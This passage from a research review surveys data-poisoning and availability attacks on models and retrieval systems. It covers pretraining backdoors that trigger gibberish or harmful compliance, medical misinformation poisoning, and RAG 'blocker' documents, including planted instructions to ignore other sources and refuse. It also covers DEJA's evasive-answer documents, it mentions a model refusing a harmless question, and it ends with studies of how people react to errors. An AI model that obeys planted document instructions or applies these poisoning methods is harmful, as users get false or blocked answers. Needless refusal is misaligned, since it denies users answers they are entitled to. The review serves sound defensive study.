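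Researchers call this a shortcut. Zhe and Sakuma describe a simpler method that gives the explanation some support. The designer skips the search and adds patterns that a straight boundary can separate by class, and these also ruin the resulting model.

Shortcuts stop working when the training set contains clean images. Lu and colleagues measured how ResNet-18's accuracy on clean object pictures changed with the share of unlearnable images, using Huang's method:

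| Share of training images altered | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.0% | 94.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 19.9% |

When all the training images were altered, the network did only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing. When a fifth were left clean, it got 87% right. The added textures don't help with the clean images, so the network can reduce its loss on them only by learning what the objects look like. It may have learned from the clean images and gained little from the altered ones.

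This makes the technique nearly useless for sabotaging someone else's model. When Lu and colleagues added unlearnable images as poison, at 3 per 100 clean ones, ResNet-18 lost 0.2 points of accuracy. Owners who want to protect a collection also have a problem, because a company can mix in clean pictures from elsewhere. In 2022, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues further objected to tools that protect photographs from facial recognition, because an owner can't change a photograph that others have already copied, so a company can wait for training methods that ignore the alterations.

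Zhe and Sakuma tried to make partial alteration work in a paper first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They argue that earlier methods fail because the attacker tries to raise the loss on clean images while simulating a developer who lowers it on clean images of the same kind. Their method avoids this conflict by first training a deliberately bad model on data in which the owner's images have random wrong labels. It then restores the correct labels and searches for faint changes to the images that make a second model's parameters follow those of the bad model, step by step through training.

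The owner doesn't know the developer's network or its clean data, but can use a stand-in network and a sample of similar images. Zhe and Sakuma tested the method on four datasets and compared it with seven earlier methods. They report that only theirs lowered accuracy by more than 30% when part of the data stayed clean. This weakens the rule that unlearnable data works only if all the training data is altered. But the owner still controls a block of the developer's training set and alters the images in it, which is a much stronger position than that of an outsider who can only add a few images to a large collection.

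### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train copies of one model on their own data and send the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. A participant can poison its data or send a harmful update, and with plain averaging one huge update can outweigh all the others. In 2020, Fang and colleagues showed that attackers could degrade the shared model even when the server used averaging rules meant to resist this, but in their standard set-up the attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that in a real service with a huge number of phones, an attacker would control at most about 0.1% of the devices. At realistic shares, untargeted attacks, including new ones they designed, did little damage if the server used simple defences such as limiting the size of each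 update. Their argument is weaker for a group of a few hospitals or banks, where one dishonest member is a large share of the participants.

### Gibberish after a trigger

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so for years researchers poisoned only the later fine-tuning stage. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned them into chatbots with clean data. They assumed an attacker who could insert text at random places in the pretraining data but didn't know the model's design or how the developer would fine-tune it.

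One of their four attacks was a backdoor they called denial of service. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was a string of random characters. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, the finished chatbots answered up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger with gibberish. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models on the same measure. The attack still clearly worked at a poison share of 0.001%, but not at 0.0001%.

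All of these models were trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the share of poison mattered or the absolute amount. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

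The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It failed with 100 documents. Souly and colleagues judged success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and the increase exceeded 200 in every successfully poisoned model.

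The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. In one study, the attack succeeded with 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, and failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens. In the 2024 experiment, it succeeded with a share of 0.001%, or a million tokens, and failed with 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. The documents had different formats, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence, but it fits the idea that success depends on the absolute amount of poisoned data.

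Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. They resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when given a trigger. With Llama, increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

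This evidence has gaps. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full process of turning a model into a commercial chatbot, and further training on clean data weakened some of them. The 2024 chatbots were fine-tuned, but Zhang and colleagues had trained them on only about 5% of the data such models normally get. Both groups used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Random characters are also easy to filter out, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, at least if the developer filters every source.

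### False answers without a trigger

In another attack, closer to what a user would experience as unreliability, Zhang and colleagues wrote chats that gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest, and that favoured one brand in 50 product comparisons. The poison contained no trigger. After fine-tuning, the models leaned towards the planted answers even when the researchers reworded the questions. One model's answer to a user described Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both states.

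Anyone who asks one of these questions may get the false answer, but the damage is limited to the chosen comparisons. The poison totaled 100 million tokens, or about a million per comparison. At that rate, planting 10,000 falsehoods would take 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the training set. Fewer might be enough, since the researchers tested only one amount for this attack.

For *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (January 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained language models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. They replaced part of The Pile, a public training collection, with AI-written articles that contained false medical claims. In this scenario, an attacker only has to publish text where a web crawler will find it. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written each answer helped judge the outputs. In one test, 2,000 articles of vaccine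 misinformation, which cost about $5 to generate, made up 0.001% of the training tokens and increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks. That is ideal for an attacker who wants to harm patients. It is less useful to one who wants to discredit the model, because patients often can't recognise a false medical answer and may go on trusting the model. Such an attacker would need someone else to find and publicise the errors. The study weakens the assumption that test scores would always alert a developer to poisoning that works without a trigger, since common benchmarks may miss errors that cluster in one part of a field.

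### A coding model that got worse

The clearest example of a general decline in a language model's performance comes from research on protecting code. In *Train in Vain* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues wanted to let programmers publish working code that would harm any model trained on it. The only earlier tool of this kind, CoProtector (2022), didn't damage models unless the owner poisoned the entire dataset, and most of its changes stopped the code from compiling.

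FunPoison, a method developed by Xiao and colleagues, inserts short statements that don't change what a program does. For example, a statement might create a variable and look up its identity without using the result. When the researchers altered 191 of the 1,908 functions in a widely used Java library, the library still passed all 57,764 of its tests. But a model trained on the altered code learns to predict every token, including those in the inserted statements, and begins to put similar fragments in the code it writes, where they often don't fit.

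The main experiment used 100,000 Java functions to fine-tune DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 31% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt. Fine-tuning on clean code raised this to 38%, while fine-tuning on code with FunPoison's statements in 10% of the functions lowered it from 31% to 20%. On a second set of problems, the poisoned version scored 16% and the clean version 41%. Two 7-billion-parameter models each scored about 8 points lower with poisoned data than with clean data.

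Xiao and colleagues also put the same fragments in branches of the program that never run. With fragments in 10% of the functions, the model scored 38%, the same as with clean code, and with fragments in all of them it scored 35%. They conclude that the damage comes from placing fragments among the statements that do run. One possible reason is that a model can copy a whole unused branch without harm, while a stray fragment in the main code can break the program.

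No trigger was involved, and the model got worse at its main job, so this is availability poisoning in the full sense. But poisoning 10% of the data meant poisoning 10,000 functions. A developer who tests the fine-tuned model will also see that it does worse than the original, and can go back to the original. If the pretraining data were poisoned, the developer would have no clean original to return to, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test pretraining from scratch. They also tested only Java.

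### Can 250 documents ruin a model?

The attack tested by Zhang and colleagues, and later by Souly and colleagues, makes a model produce gibberish only after a trigger, so the later results do not show that a few hundred web pages could make a chatbot useless. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) overstates the earlier result when it says that the attack was meant to "impair the model's overall functionality" and that a poison share of 0.001% achieved this. The table compares the main language-model experiments by whether the effect depends on a trigger.

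| Experiment | Amount of poison | Trigger needed? | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.001% of tokens, about 1 million | Yes | None found |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Yes | Text stayed coherent |
| False comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.1% of tokens, about 100 million | No | Wrong answers to the chosen comparisons |
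| Vaccine misinformation (Alber and colleagues) | 2,000 articles, about 1 million tokens | No | More harmful medical answers; benchmark scores unchanged |
| FunPoison (Xiao and colleagues) | 10,000 functions, 10% of the fine-tuning data | No | Success rate fell from 38% to 20% |

None of these studies shows a small, fixed number of documents lowering a model's general ability. Souly and colleagues looked for such damage in a Pythia model trained on about 5,000 poisoned examples, twenty times the well-known figure of 250, and then on some clean data. Its scores on eight standard tests differed from the clean model's by at most one point. One small side effect was that the Pythia models sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but more clean training soon corrected this.

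The backdoor worked because only gibberish followed the trigger in the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up about one token in 600,000. If the attacker had left the trigger out of them, a model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have produced gibberish no more often than that, and hardly any user would have seen it.

An attacker might choose a common phrase as the trigger so that many users type it, but such a phrase also occurs in clean documents, where sensible text follows it. If it occurs in a million of them, 250 poisoned documents account for only 0.025% of its uses. An attack with a rare trigger needs few poisoned documents, but users are unlikely to type the trigger.

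The trade-off is weaker in fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and may contain few clean examples of the phrase. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. People who ask about a particular company or politician could then see the model fail, though again only on inputs with the chosen words. Getting examples into a fine-tuning set is also harder than publishing a web page, since developers often check that data by hand.

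The 250-document result matters for an attack on reliability if someone other than the user supplies the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could put a trigger on their own web pages so that a language model that retrieves a page can't produce anything useful from it. A saboteur could do the same on pages that a search component is likely to fetch, and ordinary users would then get gibberish without typing the trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested only triggers in the user's own message, so we don't yet know whether this would work through retrieved pages.

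## Experiments on retrieval systems: blocked answers and conflicting evidence

Someone who can add a page to a retrieval system's document collection can write one that, without any trigger, makes the system decline to answer, answer vaguely, or treat the sound documents it found as unreliable. Researchers have studied these attacks less than attacks that plant falsehoods. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, sorts attacks by whether they threaten accuracy, privacy or fairness, and has no separate class for availability.

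### Getting found and changing the answer

The search component of a retrieval system converts every document and question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It then passes the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, often five of them, to the language model. A planted document has an effect only if it is among them and changes how the model uses the others, which usually contain the right answer.

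Getting a planted document retrieved is the easier part, because a text that repeats the question will usually match it closely. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) got over 97% of their planted documents into the top five results, even though the database also held 2.6 million Wikipedia documents or 8.8 million web documents. The proportion of poisoned documents, which matters so much in training, hardly matters here. But because each document was matched so closely to one question, none was retrieved for any of the other questions tested.

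A planted document can change the answer by pushing a sound document out of the top five, or by affecting how the model uses the documents that remain. Shafran and colleagues checked that the content of the planted text contributed to their results, and not just the loss of a sound document. A 2026 study described below gave the model a sixth document so that no sound document was lost. In both studies, the model failed even though the documents it received contained the right answer.

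### Blocker documents

Shafran and colleagues wanted to make a system refuse to answer a question it could otherwise answer. They assumed an attacker who knows the exact wording of the question, can add one document and keep editing it, and can query the system without limit. The attacker doesn't know which language model or search component the system uses. Their examples include a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries and an employee who wants to hide customer complaints. A refusal suits these attackers because language models often refuse anyway, and nobody can fact-check a refusal. But they only want to suppress information on one subject, and have no reason to drive users away from the system.

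The researchers compared three kinds of blocker document. The first contained an instruction to ignore everything else and refuse. A separate language model wrote the second to make refusal seem appropriate. An automated search produced the third by repeatedly altering a short string of text and keeping the changes that brought the system's reply closer to a refusal.

Shafran and colleagues counted a question as jammed if the system answered it, correctly or not, before they added the blocker and didn't answer it afterwards. They left out questions the system had already failed to answer, since an attacker would have no reason to block those. They used GPT-4 to judge whether a reply answered the question, because refusals vary a lot. One model, asked how many seasons a television series had, described what the documents covered and apologised at length, but didn't give a number.

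The experiments used 100 questions from each collection and six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Blockers found by automated search jammed between 28% and 73% of the questions, depending on the model, the collection and the excuse the attacker wanted the model to give. Planted instructions jammed between 5% and 90%. They worked only on models that follow instructions found in documents, and worked best when the excuse was a lack of information. Texts written by another language model did worst in nearly every setting, jamming between 1% and 53% of the questions.

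Blockers built for one model rarely worked on another. Success fell to between 0% and 19% among the six models, and to 13% or less on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers built directly against three commercial models did better, blocking answers to 30%, 10% and 30% of the questions, but these figures are very rough because they come from only ten questions per model. An attacker therefore needs extensive access to the target system. The search took 160 rounds on average and tried about 32 variants in each, so one blocker required around 5,000 queries. An owner who limits repeated questions could make this attack impractical.

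The defences had mixed results:

- **Filtering odd text.** The blockers found by search look like gibberish. Their average perplexity was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents, so a filter could separate the two almost perfectly. Planted instructions read normally and would pass.
- **Rewording the question.** This cut the success rate to between 2% and 16%. In most settings the search component still fetched the blocker for 59% to 79% of the rewordings, so most of the protection came from the blocker losing its effect on the model. Rewording had a cost even without an attack, because the system stopped answering 5% to 14% of questions and began answering 6% to 10%.
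- **Retrieving more documents.** Going from three documents to ten reduced the success rate from 72% to 26% on one model, but only from 60% to 51% on another.
- **Training the model to ignore instructions in documents.** One such method, SecAlign, held both planted instructions and search-built blockers to 20% or less. Another, StruQ, weakened most planted instructions but usually made the search-built blockers more effective. This test used only 20 questions.

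A blocker stops the system from answering one question, and often only one wording of it. To make a system unreliable for its users in general, an attacker would need a blocker for every common question. Shafran and colleagues leave open whether a single document could block a whole class of questions.

### Fluent answers that tell the user nothing

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls soft failures, in which the answer is fluent and on topic but avoids committing to the facts the user asked for. An owner who counts refusals will notice a sudden increase in them but would miss these failures. One poisoned answer mentioned the correct place, Bass Lake, but surrounded it with invented alternatives and warnings about inconsistent archives.

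A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5, based on how fully it resolved the question, how specific its facts were and how much of it was padding. A score of 4 or more meant a useful answer, 2.0 to 3.5 a soft failure, and less than 2 a refusal. The Bass Lake answer's score fell from 5.0 before the attack to 2.8 after it. Four graduate students rated 50 answers from each dataset, and their ratings mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

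The attack, called DEJA, exploits the way developers train models to hedge when the evidence is uncertain. It uses a language model to write a document that makes good evidence look uncertain, for example by claiming that the sources conflict, that the question is a matter of opinion, or that the answer depends on details the user hasn't given. It then revises the document until the target system's answers are vague enough.

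The researchers started with 100 questions from each of three datasets: simple factual questions (Natural Questions), questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA) and questions about personal finance (FiQA). They kept the questions that the system answered usefully before the attack. For comparison, they adapted three earlier attacks to produce vague answers, including PoisonedRAG, which was designed to make a system give a false answer chosen by the attacker. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with one of the two search components.

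| Attack | Natural Questions: vague | Natural Questions: refused | HotpotQA: vague | HotpotQA: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 42% | 30% | 16% | 79% |
| Blocker documents | 39% | 33% | 27% | 38% |
| PoisonedRAG | 65% | 6% | 29% | 39% |
| DEJA | 92% | 1% | 80% | 14% |

DEJA is clearly the best of these attacks at producing vague answers without refusals. Its advantage in ruining answers overall is less consistent. On Natural Questions it ruined 93% of answers, while the others ruined 71% or 72%. On HotpotQA, planted instructions ruined 95% and DEJA 94%. An attacker who doesn't care whether the owner notices may do just as well with planted instructions, which are cruder. The comparison also favours DEJA because the earlier attacks were built for other purposes.

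When the researchers ran a standard refusal classifier on DEJA's results, it found almost no refusals, even on HotpotQA, where up to 14% of the answers had usefulness scores in the refusal range. The classifier was developed to recognise refusals of harmful requests, and it apparently treats a polite explanation that evidence is missing as a normal answer. An owner would instead have to measure whether answers are useful, which requires a judge that can recognise a good answer.

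The defences that worked against search-built blockers did little here. On personal finance, the planted documents had lower perplexity than the genuine ones, so a filter for high-perplexity text would have removed genuine documents first. Rewording the questions lowered the rate of soft failures on Natural Questions only from 97% to 91%. Retrieving ten documents instead of four didn't help, and on Mistral-7B the rate rose from 86% to 92%.

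DEJA's documents also transferred much better. Those written against Llama-2-7B caused soft failures on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attacker can therefore prepare them on a private copy of an open model without querying the target system. On Natural Questions, preparing one document took less than two and a half minutes on average on a server with eight graphics processors, so covering 1,000 common questions would take about 40 hours. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also report that a single document often affects three to five related questions. If the attacker can get the pages indexed, a broad attack on a system that indexes the open web looks much more feasible with DEJA than with blockers.

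The usefulness score doesn't account for whether a hedge is justified, so an honest report that the sources disagree can get the same score as an evasion. The absolute rates also depend on which model judges the answers. For the same attack, the soft failure rate ranged from 81% to 91% across four language models used as judges. The researchers expect users to blame gaps in the document collection, which would delay an investigation, but they didn't test this on users.

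### When the documents really disagree

The disagreements in DEJA's documents are mostly invented, but real collections contain many genuine ones, and not all of them call for the same response. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 and another gives 1956, and both are right because the second is about a professor with the same name. A third gives 1998, which is false. A good answer would give both correct years, identify the person each belongs to, and leave out 1998. A system would omit the professor's birth year if it always picked the most common answer, and would include the false year if it reported every disagreement.

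The researchers built a test of 500 such questions. On average, each question has 2.2 valid answers and comes with 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. The number of documents supporting each valid answer varies, as it does on the web. The best ordinary retrieval system they tried, based on Llama 3.3 70B, got fewer than a third of the questions fully right. Systems did worse as support for the different answers became more uneven.

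The paper's method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document. The copies then debate for several rounds, and another copy combines the results. This raised accuracy on existing tests, by up to 11.4 percentage points on ambiguous questions and 15.8 on questions with misleading documents, but it left much of the new test unsolved. A saboteur needs no special technique to exploit this weakness, because a few plausible pages that contradict the sound ones are enough to make a question hard.

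Disagreement can also arise because several people are trying to steer the same answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that the questions most worth poisoning, such as which games console is better, attract rivals. They ran seven known attacks against each other, with each attacker promoting a different false answer. One version of PoisonedRAG succeeded on 74% of questions alone but 8% against rivals. The strongest attack, GASLITE, fell from 87% to 58%. Much of PoisonedRAG's loss came at the search stage, where rivals' documents took the available places and its retrieval score fell from 0.97 to 0.10.

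This hurts an attacker who wants the system to give a particular false answer, but users don't necessarily benefit, because an attack also fails when a rival's false answer wins. Someone who only wants the system to be unreliable can't really lose such a contest. Several companies, each promoting its own product, could also make a system unreliable without intending to.

### A knowledge base that decays

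Document collections also get worse through neglect, as pages go out of date and people copy figures wrongly. Yang, Ma and Du (2026) simulated this in *RAGSTRESS*, using an exam that covers 57 academic subjects. They had a language model turn each question into a short reference article and write 12 corrupted versions of it, covering four types of error at three levels of severity. Five models answered 700 multiple-choice questions with different selections of these documents. The table's results for the types of error are from the middle level of severity.

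| Documents available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 87% | 77% | 83% | 42% |
| Sound | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Off-topic filler | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Wrong numbers | 96% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| False facts | 73% | 53% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Contradictions | 88% | 41% | 60% | 36% | 23% |
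| All versions mixed | 95% | 82% | 91% | 82% | 75% |

False statements did far more damage than clutter. Every model did worse when given only false statements than when given no documents. How well a model could answer on its own didn't predict how often false statements misled it. Qwen3-32B could answer more of the questions on its own than Opus 4.6 but was misled far more often.

Contradictions of moderate severity hurt four of the five models more than subtle or obvious ones did. Sonnet 4 scored 41% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with subtle or obvious ones. Perhaps a moderate contradiction is clear enough to change the answer but not absurd enough for the model to reject it. But a language model assigned the severity levels and no person checked them, so the pattern could be an accident of how it wrote the documents.

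The "contradictions" in this experiment were mainly between one wrong document and what the model already knew, which is also narrower than the name suggests. Each question had only one article of a given type and severity, so the model saw one relevant document, which was wrong, along with articles about other questions. Sound and corrupted versions of the same article appeared together only in the mixed collection. About 79% of the documents retrieved there were corrupted, yet the models still got 75% to 95% of the answers right. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because half of the corrupted versions contained only wrong numbers or filler. The filler was meant to contain nothing useful, but it raised Opus 4.6 from 79% to 99%, so many of those documents probably still contained the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of flooding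 a collection with useless text.

The most worrying result for a system's owner is that Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the mixed collection than with no documents. An owner who saw this would have reason to switch retrieval off, much as Barreno and colleagues imagined an administrator switching off an intrusion detector. Because the test was multiple-choice, it couldn't measure how often the models would have hedged or refused. Varying how many of the five documents are corrupted would show the decline most directly, but Yang and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

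### Using conflict to steer

Attackers who want a specific false answer must also deal with the uncorrupted documents that contradict it. Two attacks from 2026 do this in opposite ways.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed the PURPOSE attack to beat systems that check retrieved documents for conflicts. Its documents accept the known facts and add an invented recent event that changes the answer. For example, a false document would report that a company's well-known chief executive had recently handed the job to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 3, a language model rated the conflict between these documents and the known facts at 1.15 on Natural Questions, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 for three earlier attacks. PURPOSE had the highest success rate in 35 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and conflict-checking method. Against AstuteRAG, which makes the model compare the documents with its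 own knowledge, PURPOSE got DeepSeek-V3.2 to give only the false answer to 58% of the questions, compared with 24% for the best earlier attack.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested documents that state the conflict openly, naming the correct answer and dismissing it as a common mistake. One short passage says that a season of the series *Chicago Fire* has 24 episodes and explains the true figure of 23 as an old counting error. On Natural Questions, the false answer appeared in 89% of Mistral-7B's replies but only 44% of GPT-5.5's. Removing the denial lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 17 percentage points across four models. The defense AstuteRAG cut the success rate from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% on Mistral-7B. These figures may be too high, because a reply counted as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere, even next to the right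 one.

Zhurekbay and colleagues state that they aren't trying to reduce availability. Their attack and PURPOSE both need the model to give one confident answer, so each supplies a reason to prefer the false one. DEJA instead gives the model reasons for doubt and leaves the question open. A saboteur's task is easier in one respect, because a steering attack that only partly succeeds can still leave the user with an unclear answer. When PURPOSE attacked a MADAM-RAG system built on DeepSeek-V3.2, 39% of the replies on Natural Questions gave only the false answer and another 25% presented both answers as plausible. The replies that presented both are a partial failure for an attacker trying to steer users, but they may be good enough for one trying to make the system useless.

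### Replacing five documents one at a time

Suppose a customer asks how long a boiler's guarantee lasts. The true answer is five years, and all five retrieved documents give that figure. An attacker replaces them one by one with documents that give two years instead.

To work out what the system should do, assume that only these two answers are possible and that they are equally likely before the system reads anything. Also assume that each document is independently right 80% of the time. Each document then multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If s documents say five years and f say two years:

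odds that five years is right = 4^(s − f) to 1

Whether the system should answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, the system should answer when the chance of being right is above c/(c + 1). The threshold is 75% when c is 3, 90% when c is 9, and 99% when c is 99.

| Planted documents | Chance that "five years" is right | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99% |
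|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | Five years | Five years | Five years |
| 1 | 98.5% | Five years | Five years | No firm answer |
| 2 | 80% | Five years | No firm answer | No firm answer |
| 3 | 20% | Two years | No firm answer | No firm answer |
| 4 | 1.5% | Two years | Two years | No firm answer |
| 5 | 0.1% | Two years | Two years | Two years |

At the 75% threshold, an attacker needs three planted documents to produce a false answer, and fewer than three have no effect. At 90%, the attacker needs four to produce a false answer but only two to prevent a firm answer. At 99%, a false answer takes all five, and a single document prevents a firm answer. More generally, if the system requires t of the five documents to agree, where t is at least 3, the attacker needs t planted documents to get the false answer and 6 − t to make the system lose the right one. Raising t by one therefore makes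 it one document harder to produce a false answer and one document easier to block the right one.

"No firm answer" can mean a hedge or a refusal. With three documents against two, a hedge is usually better. The system can tell the customer that most sources say five years and two say two years, and point to the manufacturer's page so the customer can check. If the customer can't check and a mistake would be serious, the system should abstain. It should also abstain when it has nothing useful to report, for example when four planted documents each give a different figure and the five documents support five different answers. Inconsistent falsehoods like these work for a saboteur, but an attacker who wants customers to believe the answer is two years needs the planted documents to agree.

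The calculation assumes that the documents are independent, but three of them come from one attacker. If the system could detect that the three documents giving "two years" had a common author and counted them as one, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of five years instead of 4 to 1 against. Information from the model's training can also count as evidence, which would help with a famous fact but probably not with the guarantee on a new boiler.

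Real models can be much easier to block than the table suggests. One contrary document out of five leaves a 98.5% chance that the majority is right, which is enough for most purposes. Yet DEJA spoiled over 90% of Llama-2-7B's answers to factual questions with one planted document against five others. Its documents often make claims about the evidence, such as that the sources conflict, instead of offering a rival answer. The model apparently accepts these claims without checking them against the other documents. A system that checked whether those documents disagree with each other could ignore an invented conflict and still be cautious about real ones.

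### What caution costs

Shafran and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off in how developers train models. Among three 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B had the highest overall score on DecodingTrust, a set of tests for safety and trustworthiness, and was the easiest to jam. This may be because such tests give higher scores to models that decline risky requests, and a blocker exploits that tendency. But the comparison covered only three models, one of them was a different version in the safety tests, and other safety rankings matched the jamming results poorly. Some refusals also happened without an attack. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer where *Sex and the City* takes place because the question set off its filter for sexual content.

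The PURPOSE experiments provide better evidence, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran each conflict-checking method with and without an attack. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on 100 factual questions. FaithfulRAG checks the documents' individual facts against the model's knowledge.

| Method | Right answer given, no attack | Right answer given, under attack | Only the false answer, under attack | Neither answer, under attack |
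|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict check | 77% | 32% | 67% | 1% |
| FaithfulRAG | 66% | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| MADAM-RAG | 36% | 33% | 11% | 56% |
| AstuteRAG | 89% | 84% | 9% | 7% |

Replies that presented both answers count as giving the right one. MADAM-RAG cut false answers from 67% to 11%, but more than half of the questions got neither answer. Even without an attack, the system answered only 36% of questions correctly, less than half as many as with no conflict check. This loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model. With Llama 3.3 70B and no attack, MADAM-RAG and the plain system both answered 74% correctly.

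AstuteRAG did better than the plain system both with and without an attack. It avoided the trade-off, at least on these questions, by drawing on GPT-5.2's own knowledge, which could be used to confirm the sound documents and expose the false one. FaithfulRAG also uses the model's knowledge but did worse than the plain system, so the way a method combines the two sources also matters. Most of the questions in this dataset are about facts that a large model has probably seen many times in training. An attack would be more likely to work on questions about last week's price or a company's internal rules, where the model has only the documents to rely on.

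## Experiments with people: how errors change trust and reliance

An attacker who has made a system less accurate still needs its users to notice the errors and stop using the system. Most experiments on how people respond to errors used forecasting programs whose mistakes occurred naturally, and only a few added errors on purpose. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on inputs designed to fool AI models and judged that only nine dealt meaningfully with the people who use those models.

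### Abandoning a better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with about 2,400 people. In three of them, participants read the applications of past business students and predicted how each had ranked in their class. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing air passengers. The researchers built a statistical model from the same information. The participants' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

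In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both, or neither, along with the true results for any forecasts they saw. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or a person's. In all four studies, people who had seen the model's forecasts chose the model less often than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model do better.

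Participants were more forgiving of people than of the model. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after seeing their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

The effect was modest, however. Among participants in the largest study who believed the model was more likely than they were to get a forecast exactly right, 63% bet on the model if they hadn't seen it perform, and 55% did if they had. Dietvorst and colleagues ran this study to check an earlier result, because previous similar experiments had produced weaker results.

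Part of the lost confidence was also justified. Participants who had not seen the model perform expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed about 6. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, which was closer but still too high. People who already know that a tool makes mistakes have presumably lowered their expectations somewhat, so planted errors might deter them less than they would a newcomer.

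### Later tests of algorithm aversion

Other studies have compared how people treat a human and a computer adviser after the same mistake, with mixed results. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes a study co-written by Andrew Prahl in which people relied on a human adviser only about 5% less after an error, but were much less forgiving of an algorithm. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) didn't find this difference. Their 87 participants managed flood defences and forecast a river's level ten times, with identical advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or an expert. The advice was badly wrong in the first round, costing anyone who followed it 30% of their starting money, and good from then on.

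Leffrang and colleagues measured how far people moved their forecasts towards the advice. Someone who first forecasts 200 cm, hears 300 cm from the adviser and settles on 240 cm has given the advice a weight of 40%. The average weight was 40% for the algorithm and 31% for the expert. Participants didn't turn against the algorithm more than against the expert straight after the error, and their use of the algorithm's advice grew faster over the later rounds.

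With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so people could weigh one bad forecast against a track record, which chatbot users rarely have. Still, if use recovers after a single error, a saboteur has to cause repeated errors to keep use low.

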